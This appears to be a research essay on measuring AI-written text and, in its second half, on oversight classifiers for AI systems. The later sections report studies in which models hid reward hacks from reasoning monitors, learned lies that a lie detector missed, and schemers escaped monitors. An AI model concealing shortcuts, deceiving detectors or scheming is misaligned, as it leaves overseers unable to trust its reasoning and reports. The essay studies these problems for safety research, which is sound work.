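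People who edit AI drafts don't seem to pay much attention to AI-associated words. Participants in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) revised AI drafts to match their own style. Their versions had five times as many contractions as the drafts, but participants often left AI-associated words in. "Delve" didn't appear in any text from the study, so they had no chance to remove it. The participants were trying to sound like themselves, and someone who feared being accused of using AI might edit more carefully.

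Newer models are probably the main reason that some marker words kept declining after 2024. Authors may have started the decline in spring 2024, since Geng and Trotta's monthly data show the words' frequency beginning to fall just as they became notorious. CHI takes submissions once a year, so its papers can't be used to test this.

Detection could have contributed to changes in public writing even if authors did nothing differently, because developers may fix writing habits in their models that embarrass users, as with ChatGPT's em dashes.

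### Separating authors' choices from models' changes

Published text alone can't show whether writing has changed to avoid detection. Suppose 30% of abstracts begin as AI drafts, and the model uses a marker word in 20% of those drafts. The word then appears in 6% of abstracts. That share falls to 0.6% if a new model uses the word in only 2% of drafts, or if the model stays the same and authors delete the word nine times out of ten. Drafts saved by a writing tool with its users' permission could distinguish the two explanations, because the word would be ten times as common in the drafts if authors were deleting it.

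Another approach is to compare pairs of words that models use equally often, where one has become notorious as a sign of AI writing. If use of that word falls faster, authors are probably avoiding it. This would be a fairer test than comparing "delve" with "significant", which differ in much more than reputation.

Researchers could also follow authors who don't use AI, because a new model can't change their drafts. If these authors now use "delve" less than they did before ChatGPT, they are probably avoiding it. In CHI papers as a whole, the word has only fallen back to about its 2022 level. But Kosch and colleagues didn't compare the same authors over time, and CHI grew from 637 papers in 2022 to 1,703 in 2026. Many of the 2026 papers are presumably by new authors.

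### Can perplexity reveal avoidance?

Doshi and Li (2025), in *Writing in Symbiosis*, did follow some of the same people. They collected computer science papers and public messages from the chat platform Discord, all from 2021 to 2024, and scored each text with two language models. One was a version of GPT-2 that they had trained only on text from before 2022. The other was Llama-3-8B, a more recent model from Meta. They then calculated

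perplexity gap = surprise per character under the old model − surprise per character under the newer model.

A wide gap means the newer model predicts the text much better, which Doshi and Li treat as a sign of AI-era style. By mid-2023 the average gap had widened by 23% in Discord messages and 15% in papers. It then narrowed from its peak by 18% and 12% respectively. Doshi and Li conclude that authors were actively avoiding AI style because it had become stigmatised.

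A simpler explanation is that Llama-3-8B was trained on text written up to about March 2023, which included events and phrases from 2022 that were missing from the old model's training data. This would widen the gap between the two models' scores for text from that period, and the gap would shrink again for later text about things in neither model's training data. For example, a message from early 2023 might score 0.80 under the old model and 0.60 under Llama, a gap of 0.20. If a message from 2024 scored 0.80 and 0.64, the gap would be 0.16, or 20% smaller, even though nobody had changed their style. Doshi and Li adjusted the Discord data for broad topics, but new names and phrases can appear within a topic.

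Avoidance also does not easily explain how far the gaps fell. On these figures, both ended about 1% above where they started (1.23 × 0.82 and 1.15 × 0.88). If the gap measured AI's influence on style, that influence had almost disappeared from computer science papers by 2024. Yet Kosch and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 22% of such papers showed signs of AI modification late that year.

Doshi and Li also compared the writing of 2,100 Discord users before and after ChatGPT's release. They labelled 21% of them "Resistors", whose writing showed little or no shift towards AI-era style. But this group would also include anyone who had never thought about AI and kept writing as usual. Asking a sample of these users would have helped, but Doshi and Li acknowledge they didn't check their categories with any participants.

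### People who write without AI

The evidence that people are changing their own prose to avoid suspicion is mostly anecdotal. For example, one writer told Axios about giving up em dashes. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that people who naturally write a bit like AI may edit out the resemblance, and they link to a tool that adds typos to polished text. Whoever made the tool probably expected some people to want deliberate errors, but its existence doesn't show how many do.

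Writers have a reason to change their prose to avoid detection. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) asked experienced users to judge whether texts were AI-written and explain their answers. Vocabulary came up in 53% of explanations, and grammar and punctuation in 25%. These readers associated perfect grammar with AI and minor errors with people. A careful writer might therefore look more human to them by leaving in a mistake or replacing a precise word with a plainer one that AI uses less.

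So far, the measured changes are mostly towards AI-associated vocabulary, not away from it. Kosch and colleagues cite a study by Yakura and others that found AI-associated words becoming more common in unscripted academic speech on podcasts and attributed the rise to ChatGPT's release. People seem to pick up the vocabulary even when no model is writing for them. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) suggests that some authors, especially in countries where English isn't the main language, learn the words from AI or from recent papers. If they pick up a word like "underscore" this way, their own writing will look more AI-generated to any reader who counts such words.

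CHI papers didn't become plainer either. Their average score on a standard reading-ease scale, where lower means harder, fell from 28.3 in 2023 to 18.6 in 2026. The decline began before ChatGPT. Because the papers mix human and AI-assisted prose, a minority of authors could now be writing more simply even though the average fell.

Researchers could measure deliberate mistakes by comparing what people publish with what the same people write under supervision, where nobody can accuse them of using AI. If the published texts contained more mistakes, and this hadn't been true before ChatGPT, some of the mistakes would probably be deliberate.

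### What LinkedIn's 40% measures

LinkedIn reduces the reach of generic posts that look AI-generated, so its data could be more relevant here than any journal's. In August 2026 its product chief, Hari Srinivasan, reported that views of what the platform classifies as AI slop had fallen by 40% in a few weeks (Rogelberg, 2026, *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button*). According to TechRadar's *Over a million people have clicked LinkedIn's "seems like AI slop" button*, Srinivasan credited both user reports and changes to LinkedIn's detection systems, so LinkedIn had altered the classifier that produced the figure.

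If we ignore false positives, the reported number is the actual views of slop multiplied by the share that the classifier recognises. Suppose slop had 100,000 views at first and the classifier recognised 80% of them, so LinkedIn counted 80,000. The count could then fall 40%, to 48,000, because slop got fewer views, because the classifier recognised a smaller share of them, or both.

| What happened | Actual slop views afterwards | Share recognised | Views LinkedIn counts |
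|---|---|---|---|
| People saw less slop | 60,000 | 80% | 48,000 |
| People saw even less, and the classifier improved | 50,000 | 96% | 48,000 |
| Slop became harder to recognise | 100,000 | 48% | 48,000 |
| Slop spread and became harder to recognise | 120,000 | 40% | 48,000 |

People probably did see less of the slop that LinkedIn can recognise, because demotion is supposed to reduce the views of flagged posts and writers had only a few weeks to adapt. But we can't tell from the figure whether slop that the classifier missed took its place. This problem will get worse if LinkedIn keeps using the same measure, because a growing share of the slop that people still see will be slop the classifier can't detect.

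404 Media reports that Pangram made its own count by analysing roughly a million posts that users of its browser extension scrolled past on LinkedIn, Medium, X, Reddit and Substack over two months. The count doesn't depend on LinkedIn's classifier, but it does depend on Pangram's, and it includes only posts seen by people who had chosen to install an AI detector. *Tired of AI Slop on Your LinkedIn Feed?* (Shibu, 2026) reports that LinkedIn disputes detection companies' estimates.

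### How much of the web is machine-written?

Estimates for the whole web have the same weakness. For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026), Dolezal, Alam and colleagues took monthly samples of new websites from the Internet Archive for August 2022 to May 2025 and ran Pangram on the longest paragraph of each page. By mid-2025, Pangram classified about 35% of new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

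They first tested four detectors on texts of known origin and chose Pangram, which made no mistakes on texts longer than 50 words. But the newest OpenAI model in their comparison of model versions was GPT-4o, which was a year old when their sample ended. They warn that detection may become less reliable. Pangram caught only about 20% of scientific abstracts written by Muse-Glimmer, a later model.

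Pew's estimate comes from 490,000 English-language pages in the Common Crawl web archive. An open version of Pangram flagged 10% of the pages collected in July 2026, and 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date, so the 35% figure may not represent other recent pages. It matches the Internet Archive estimate, but both studies used Pangram detectors, which could miss the same texts.

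Pew Research Center checked its results against Pangram's commercial detector, and the two agreed on 96% of pages. But high agreement is easy to reach when most pages are plainly human. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.61. These figures imply that the detectors agreed on a little under half of the pages that at least one of them flagged.

The share of pages that a detector flags can be turned into an estimate of the real share:

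real share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (catch rate − false positive rate).

Pew's data give a good estimate of the false positive rate. The open detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, when people must have written nearly all of them. The share of AI text it catches on the current web is unknown, and that share makes a large difference.

| Assumed catch rate | Real share of all pages (10% flagged) | Real share of dated recent pages (35% flagged) |
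|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 38% |
| 72% | 13% | 48% |
| 40% | 23% | 87% |

The catch rate on the dated pages can't be much below 35%, because the real share of AI text would then exceed 100%. Within that limit, the same scan could mean that AI text is on a tenth of all pages or on nearly a quarter. A falling catch rate would also hide growth. If it dropped from 90% to 72% over a year, the flagged share could stay at 10% while the real share rose by more than a quarter.

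Marker words can mislead in the same way. The share of .com pages that the detector flagged rose from 3.8% to 9.4% in the two years after early 2024, but the AI vocabulary in Pew's data hardly changed. Anyone who relied on that vocabulary might have concluded that AI writing had stopped spreading.

*Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) tries to avoid this by choosing new markers for each year. It estimates that AI influenced 15.3% of engineering abstracts in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025. But it chooses the words that best separate each year from 2022, so ordinary changes in language can also raise the estimate. Running the same procedure on two years before ChatGPT would show how much these changes raise it.

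### Auditing with texts of known origin

A better measure starts with texts whose origin is known without using a detector. Researchers could supervise people writing posts, generate others with current models, and put some of the generated posts through humanizers. Running all of these through a platform's classifier every month would give the current catch rate and false positive rate needed for the formula above. The texts would have to be new each time and kept secret, or the classifier could learn to recognise them.

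An audit of 100 machine-written posts would be enough to detect a large drop in the detection rate for machine text. The margin of error would be about 8 percentage points at a detection rate of 80% and 10 points at 48%, so researchers could easily tell the two rates apart.

LinkedIn's 40% figure needs a different audit because the company is targeting generic writing, whoever produced it. LinkedIn could draw a random sample of the posts that members see, weighted towards widely viewed ones, and have editors rate them without seeing the classifier's scores. If the editors used the same definition of slop before and after a change, their ratings would show whether the share of views going to slop had fallen.

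Audits of machine text need the right mix of models and editing, and larger samples won't correct a wrong mix. Catch rates differ greatly between models, and researchers don't know how many people use each model or how heavily they edit the text. Watermarks could help. If Anthropic let researchers search a sample of webpages for Claude's watermark, they could check how many of the marked pages a detector also flags. This would give a catch rate for published text, but it would probably be too high for Claude text in general, because heavy rewriting can remove both the watermark and the style that the detector looks for.

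## What follows for classifiers that oversee AI systems?

AI developers also use classifiers to look for misconduct in their systems' writing, reasoning and internal states. Like a text detector on a feed, these oversight classifiers produce a score that stands in for something harder to measure, such as honesty or originality. When people act on the scores, writers and text generators adapt to the feed's detector, and an AI system can adapt to the oversight classifier, because training changes it in whatever direction raises its reward.

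### Watching, choosing and training

How strongly the system adapts depends on what the developer does with the score.

| Use of the score | Example | What evasive behaviour gains |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A monitor logs suspicious actions for later study | Nothing |
| Selection | The developer releases the candidate model with the fewest alerts | It survives if a candidate already has it |
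| Training | Each alert lowers the model's reward | It becomes more common with each update |

Monitoring a model with a classifier can easily turn into selecting models by their scores. An engineer who sees alerts rising and restarts training from an earlier copy has begun to do this, even if nobody intended it as a rule. Selection can also have an effect similar to training. A feed only selects among the posts it receives, but when writers copy the successful ones, later posts have more of the features that the feed favours.

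### How much a choice can change

If a developer generates N outputs from an AI system and keeps the one a classifier scores as most innocent, any kind of output becomes at most N times as likely, however bad the classifier is. For example, if the system produces well-disguised misconduct in one output out of 10,000 and the developer chooses from 16 outputs, the kept output can be disguised misconduct only if at least one of the 16 is. The chance of that is at most 16 in 10,000.

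We can express the same limit in bits. Choosing between two options takes at most one bit of information, and choosing among N takes at most log₂ N, which is 4 bits for 16 outputs. The shift in what the system produces is smaller still. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves an upper limit on its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

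KL ≤ ln N − (N − 1)/N.

For 16 outputs, this gives 1.84 in natural-log units, or 2.65 bits. So even keeping the best of a few outputs is a form of selection, though a weak one.

Reinforcement learning can shift behaviour much further because each update builds on the last. If training doubled the odds of disguised misconduct 14 times, its share would rise from one in 10,000 to 62%. The effects of repeated selection can accumulate in the same way. A developer might pick the best of four models by their oversight scores, build four new versions from the winner, and do this seven times. Each choice supplies at most 2 bits, so all seven could supply up to 14.

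### Optimising a proxy too far

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when optimisation against an imperfect score continues for too long. They used reward models, which predict which of two answers people will prefer. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised answers against the smaller models, and scored the results with the large one.

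The small models' scores kept rising. True quality, as the large model measured it, rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original system, two formulas described the gain in true quality:

- Keeping the best of n answers: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how much true quality the optimisation adds at first, and β describes how quickly the small model's scores become misleading. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

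The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.4, to show the shape.

| Answers to choose from | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.46 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 0.00 |

With these values, choosing from 12 answers works best, and choosing from 1,400 is no better than taking one at random. A developer who looked only at the small model's score would see steady improvement down the table.

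Noise in the score explains part of the shortfall, since the highest-scoring answer is often one that the small model overrates by chance. But Gao and colleagues show that, under simple assumptions, noise only makes the gains smaller and can't make quality fall. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the small model's training examples. If longer answers were always better in those examples, for instance, the model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even after extra words have stopped helping.

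Fresh labels help with this problem, as retraining helped spam filters. If the developer covers the same distance in k stages and trains a new reward model before each, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gain of βd ln k. This assumes that α and β stay the same across stages, and Gao and colleagues expected it to fail for very short stages.

Later tests have mostly supported the general pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a system directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. But a formula shaped like the best-of-n one fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the decline remains uncertain.

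Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more optimisation a score can support if it has learned from more data. In their model, true quality varies with standard deviation σ, the score has learned from M comparisons, and K is the most that the system's KL divergence may grow. The gain is then at most

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. In the simplest case, p = 1, raising M from 600 to 300,000 lifts the data limit by only 37%. Letting the system move further than the data support gains nothing and risks the decline that Gao and colleagues saw.

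In the experiments, the best achievable quality grew with the square root of ln M, much as the theory predicts, even when about a third of the labels were deliberately wrong. But a large reward model again stood in for people. The experiments also selected or reweighted existing answers and didn't train a new system.

These results suggest that collecting many more examples of misconduct will make training against an oversight classifier only a little safer. Even that may be too optimistic. Gao and colleagues warned that their models couldn't deliberately manipulate the score, and that the formulas could fail to hold for models that can.

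### Penalising written reasoning

Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking, or earning a high reward without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to this reasoning. Open discussion of reward hacks fell by 61%, but the share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

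Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Google analysed a small run that wasn't part of any production model. The 61% refers to how often words associated with hacking appeared. Over the same period, features that suggest hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, we can work out what happened to each kind.

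| For every 100 shortcuts at the start | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, unmentioned shortcuts quadrupled while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. Use of the words fell much more than mentioned shortcuts did, perhaps because the model discussed the shortcuts more briefly or in other terms. Anyone who tracked only the words would have recorded a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. Counts of flagged posts and of words like "delve" can mislead in the same way.

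Google also examined a comparable run in which the training signal no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty suppressed them. It's weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra hacking, since reinforcement learning can reward shortcuts even without a penalty on the reasoning. The result also comes from one small run. Even so, Google treats it as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

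OpenAI had reported a similar effect in March 2025. According to Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, OpenAI's researchers penalised reasoning that revealed a plan to hack the reward, and the reasoning then changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor. As a remedy, OpenAI proposed training only against monitors that see the final output and never the reasoning.

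*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that a model's reasoning can become less informative even when classifiers score only its outputs. A model that learns to produce innocent-looking outputs may generalise the habit to its reasoning. The reasoning also affects the output that follows it, so if innocent-looking reasoning tends to lead to outputs that pass, rewarding those outputs reinforces that kind of reasoning too. The paper offers a mitigation for each problem.

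### Training with a lie detector

Penalties don't always teach a model to evade detection. Cundy and Gleave found that training with a lie detector made a model honest under some conditions and led it to lie without being detected under others.

Cundy and Gleave built about 65,000 examples in which a chatbot can tell the truth or lie about facts it has been given. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks the chatbot whether anything unusual has happened. Their lie detector was a simple classifier that read a language model's internal activity at the end of each answer. They then simulated reviewers who gave an undetected lie 2 points, a true answer 1 and a detected lie −1.

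They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these preferences in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote answers and received a score for each. In direct preference optimisation, it learned from fixed pairs of answers instead of writing its own. Three of the resulting models show the range of outcomes.

| Training method | Detector's catch rate | Answers that were lies after training |
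|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 93% |
| Reinforcement learning | 95% | 8% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 82% | 15% |

A lie earns 2 points if the detector misses it and loses 1 if the detector catches it, while the truth earns 1. If the detector catches a share q of lies, an average lie earns 2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q points, so honesty should earn more whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies. At a catch rate of 57%, an average lie earned only 0.29 points, but the model trained by reinforcement learning still lied almost every time because it had learned to tell lies the detector missed. This training method reliably produced honest models only at catch rates well above 70%.

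A classifier's average catch rate is a poor guide to how well it will work once a model can learn which lies get through. Feedback from filters similarly helped spammers learn which messages got through. A model trained with direct preference optimisation has less chance to learn which lies succeed, because it gets no feedback on its own wordings.

Cundy and Gleave could catch more lies by accepting more false alarms. The detector caught about 68% of lies when it wrongly flagged 0.1% of true answers, and about 91% when it wrongly flagged 1%. A false alarm in this kind of training leads only to an extra review, so a developer who copied the platforms' caution about false alarms could end up with a model that lies.

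The other important factor was the penalty for moving away from the original model, which had already been trained to be honest. With a catch rate of about 70%, a weak penalty left around 90% of answers as undetected lies, and a strong one brought lying close to zero. This penalty works like the cost c in the break-even rule for writers. An undetected lie earns one point more than the truth, so learning to tell it pays only if

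β × extra KL divergence < 1,

where β is now the strength of the penalty. At β = 0.05 the model can move by up to 20 units and still come out ahead, but at β = 0.2 it can move by only 5. The actual rewards came from a model that only approximated the points, so these limits are rough.

Evasion also left traces. Many of the lies scored just below the detector's threshold but well above true answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms. At the weakest penalties, the answers turned into a template that always began with the same cautious phrase. StealthRL's rewritten text had similar weaknesses.

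Cundy and Gleave recommend a lie detector that catches more than 90% of lies, training on fixed examples, a strong penalty for moving away from an honest model, and a separate monitor that isn't used in training. They don't know whether this would work for much larger models. Lie detectors tend to be more accurate on larger models, but those models may also need fewer examples to learn which lies succeed.

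### How far the comparison with spam holds

AI developers' biggest advantage over email providers and social media platforms is that they control the training and can keep a classifier out of it. The classifier then puts no direct pressure on the model, however often it runs. Email providers, by contrast, couldn't stop spammers from testing messages on their filters.

Keeping a model's reasoning out of the training signal depends on the developer's software and procedures working as intended. Google's penalty reached the reasoning by accident, and Anthropic has had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed reasoning to the training signal in Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A different error affected fewer training episodes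 for Opus 4.6. The reasoning of the older Opus 4 was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether it wanted to avoid this. Exposure makes the reasoning harder to trust, though it doesn't prove that the reasoning became less candid.

Spam was also a business, so defenders could discourage it by making it less profitable. That approach doesn't work when a model learns to hide a shortcut, because no one makes money from it. The pressure to hide it comes from the developer's own reward, so the developer can remove that pressure by changing the reward. But the model has no reason to avoid evasion except the penalties the developer has built in, and evasion can appear without anyone wanting it.

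A spam email that gets past a filter usually wastes a few seconds. Suppose a company's AI agents carry out a million tasks a day, and ten of those involve serious misconduct. A monitor that catches 99% of serious misconduct and wrongly flags 0.1% of other tasks would be excellent by the standards of spam filters. It would still miss about 37 cases a year, and the company's staff would have to review around 1,000 false alarms a day to find the real cases. Missing 37 cases may be acceptable if the misconduct consists of skipped tests, but even one may be too many if it includes sabotaging the company's security.

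A monitor's mistakes are also harder to discover than a spam filter's. Email users saw the spam that filters missed and could report it, but misconduct that a monitor misses may look like ordinary work to everyone else too. Developers can partly make up for this by planting cases of known misconduct and checking how many the monitor catches, just as researchers could audit a text detector with posts of known origin. But this test will overstate the catch rate if real misconduct has adapted to the monitor and the planted cases haven't.

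Finally, thousands of spammers each had to find or buy their own tricks, whereas all copies of an AI model share the same learned behaviour. If one copy has learned to exploit a gap in a classifier, the others can exploit it too. But a developer that finds the gap can withdraw or retrain every copy it hosts, which no email provider could do to spammers.

### Should developers train on oversight scores?

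If a developer finds misconduct but never trains against it, the system will keep misbehaving. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, reviewers preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time, but the trained model rarely lied when the detector was good enough. They also cite work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) by adding a classifier for it to a best-of-N method.

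*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively argues that developers should be more open to training on imperfect signs of good behaviour, though it accepts that such training also partly rewards hidden misconduct. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* points out that a developer who can detect misconduct can use the detector to test ways of preventing it, and perhaps to train against it. A detector that is harder to fool is more useful for both.

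The case against training a model against its monitor is strongest for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* gives a simplified example of 100 possible training runs, of which 60 would produce an honest model, 30 a schemer that the monitor catches and 10 a schemer that it misses. If training eliminates the schemers that the monitor catches and makes the other outcomes proportionally more likely, the chance of an honest model rises from 60% to 86%, but the chance of an undetected schemer also rises, from 10% to 14%. The post concludes that, if a schemer could cause a global catastrophe, developers should almost never train against such a monitor unless the training has wider benefits.

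A developer who discarded every caught schemer and started a new, independent run would end up with the same 86% and 14%, so this isn't really an argument against training in particular. Only a developer who was prepared to stop after catching a schemer would keep the risk at 10%. The effect of training on the models that the monitor would have caught matters more.

| What happens to the 30 caught schemers | Honest models | Undetected schemers |
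|---|---|---|
| The developer discards them and starts again | 86% | 14% |
| Training makes all of them honest | 90% | 10% |
| Training teaches all of them to hide | 60% | 40% |

With these numbers, training beats discarding only if it makes more than about 86% of the caught schemers honest. Cundy and Gleave's results suggest that the share could be above or below that, depending on the detector, but their models told simple lies about facts in a prompt and had no long-term plans to conceal.

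Discarding a large model is expensive, and it fails if every training run shares the flaw that produced the scheming model. But each discarded model gives the developer evidence that something went wrong, whereas penalising alerts during training can remove that evidence along with the alerts.

The training could also make undetected schemers rarer if it had wider benefits. In the pruning example, their share stays at or below the original 10% if training makes them at least a third less likely relative to honest models. Nobody has measured this effect in real schemers, so any figure for it is a guess.

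A developer could reasonably use a classifier to train against padding, flattery and careless shortcuts, but not against scheming. The first three are common, and people can check the results of training by other means. Scheming should be rare and is hard to check, so a warning from a classifier that has not been used in training is more useful. But one classifier often reads the same material for both purposes. If a developer penalises reasoning because it mentions a careless shortcut, the model may also become less open about something worse.

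A held-out classifier is useful only if it measures something that training hasn't already affected. A second lie detector that reads the same internal activity as the first might fail when the first does, much as Binoculars failed on StealthRL's text. A monitor that checks what an agent did to a company's files would be more independent.

Developers may soon be able to measure these effects. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a method for calculating which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, which the researchers tested on several training set-ups. If the method works for concealment, a developer could look for the pressure while unmentioned shortcuts were still at 11% and change the reward before they reached 36%.
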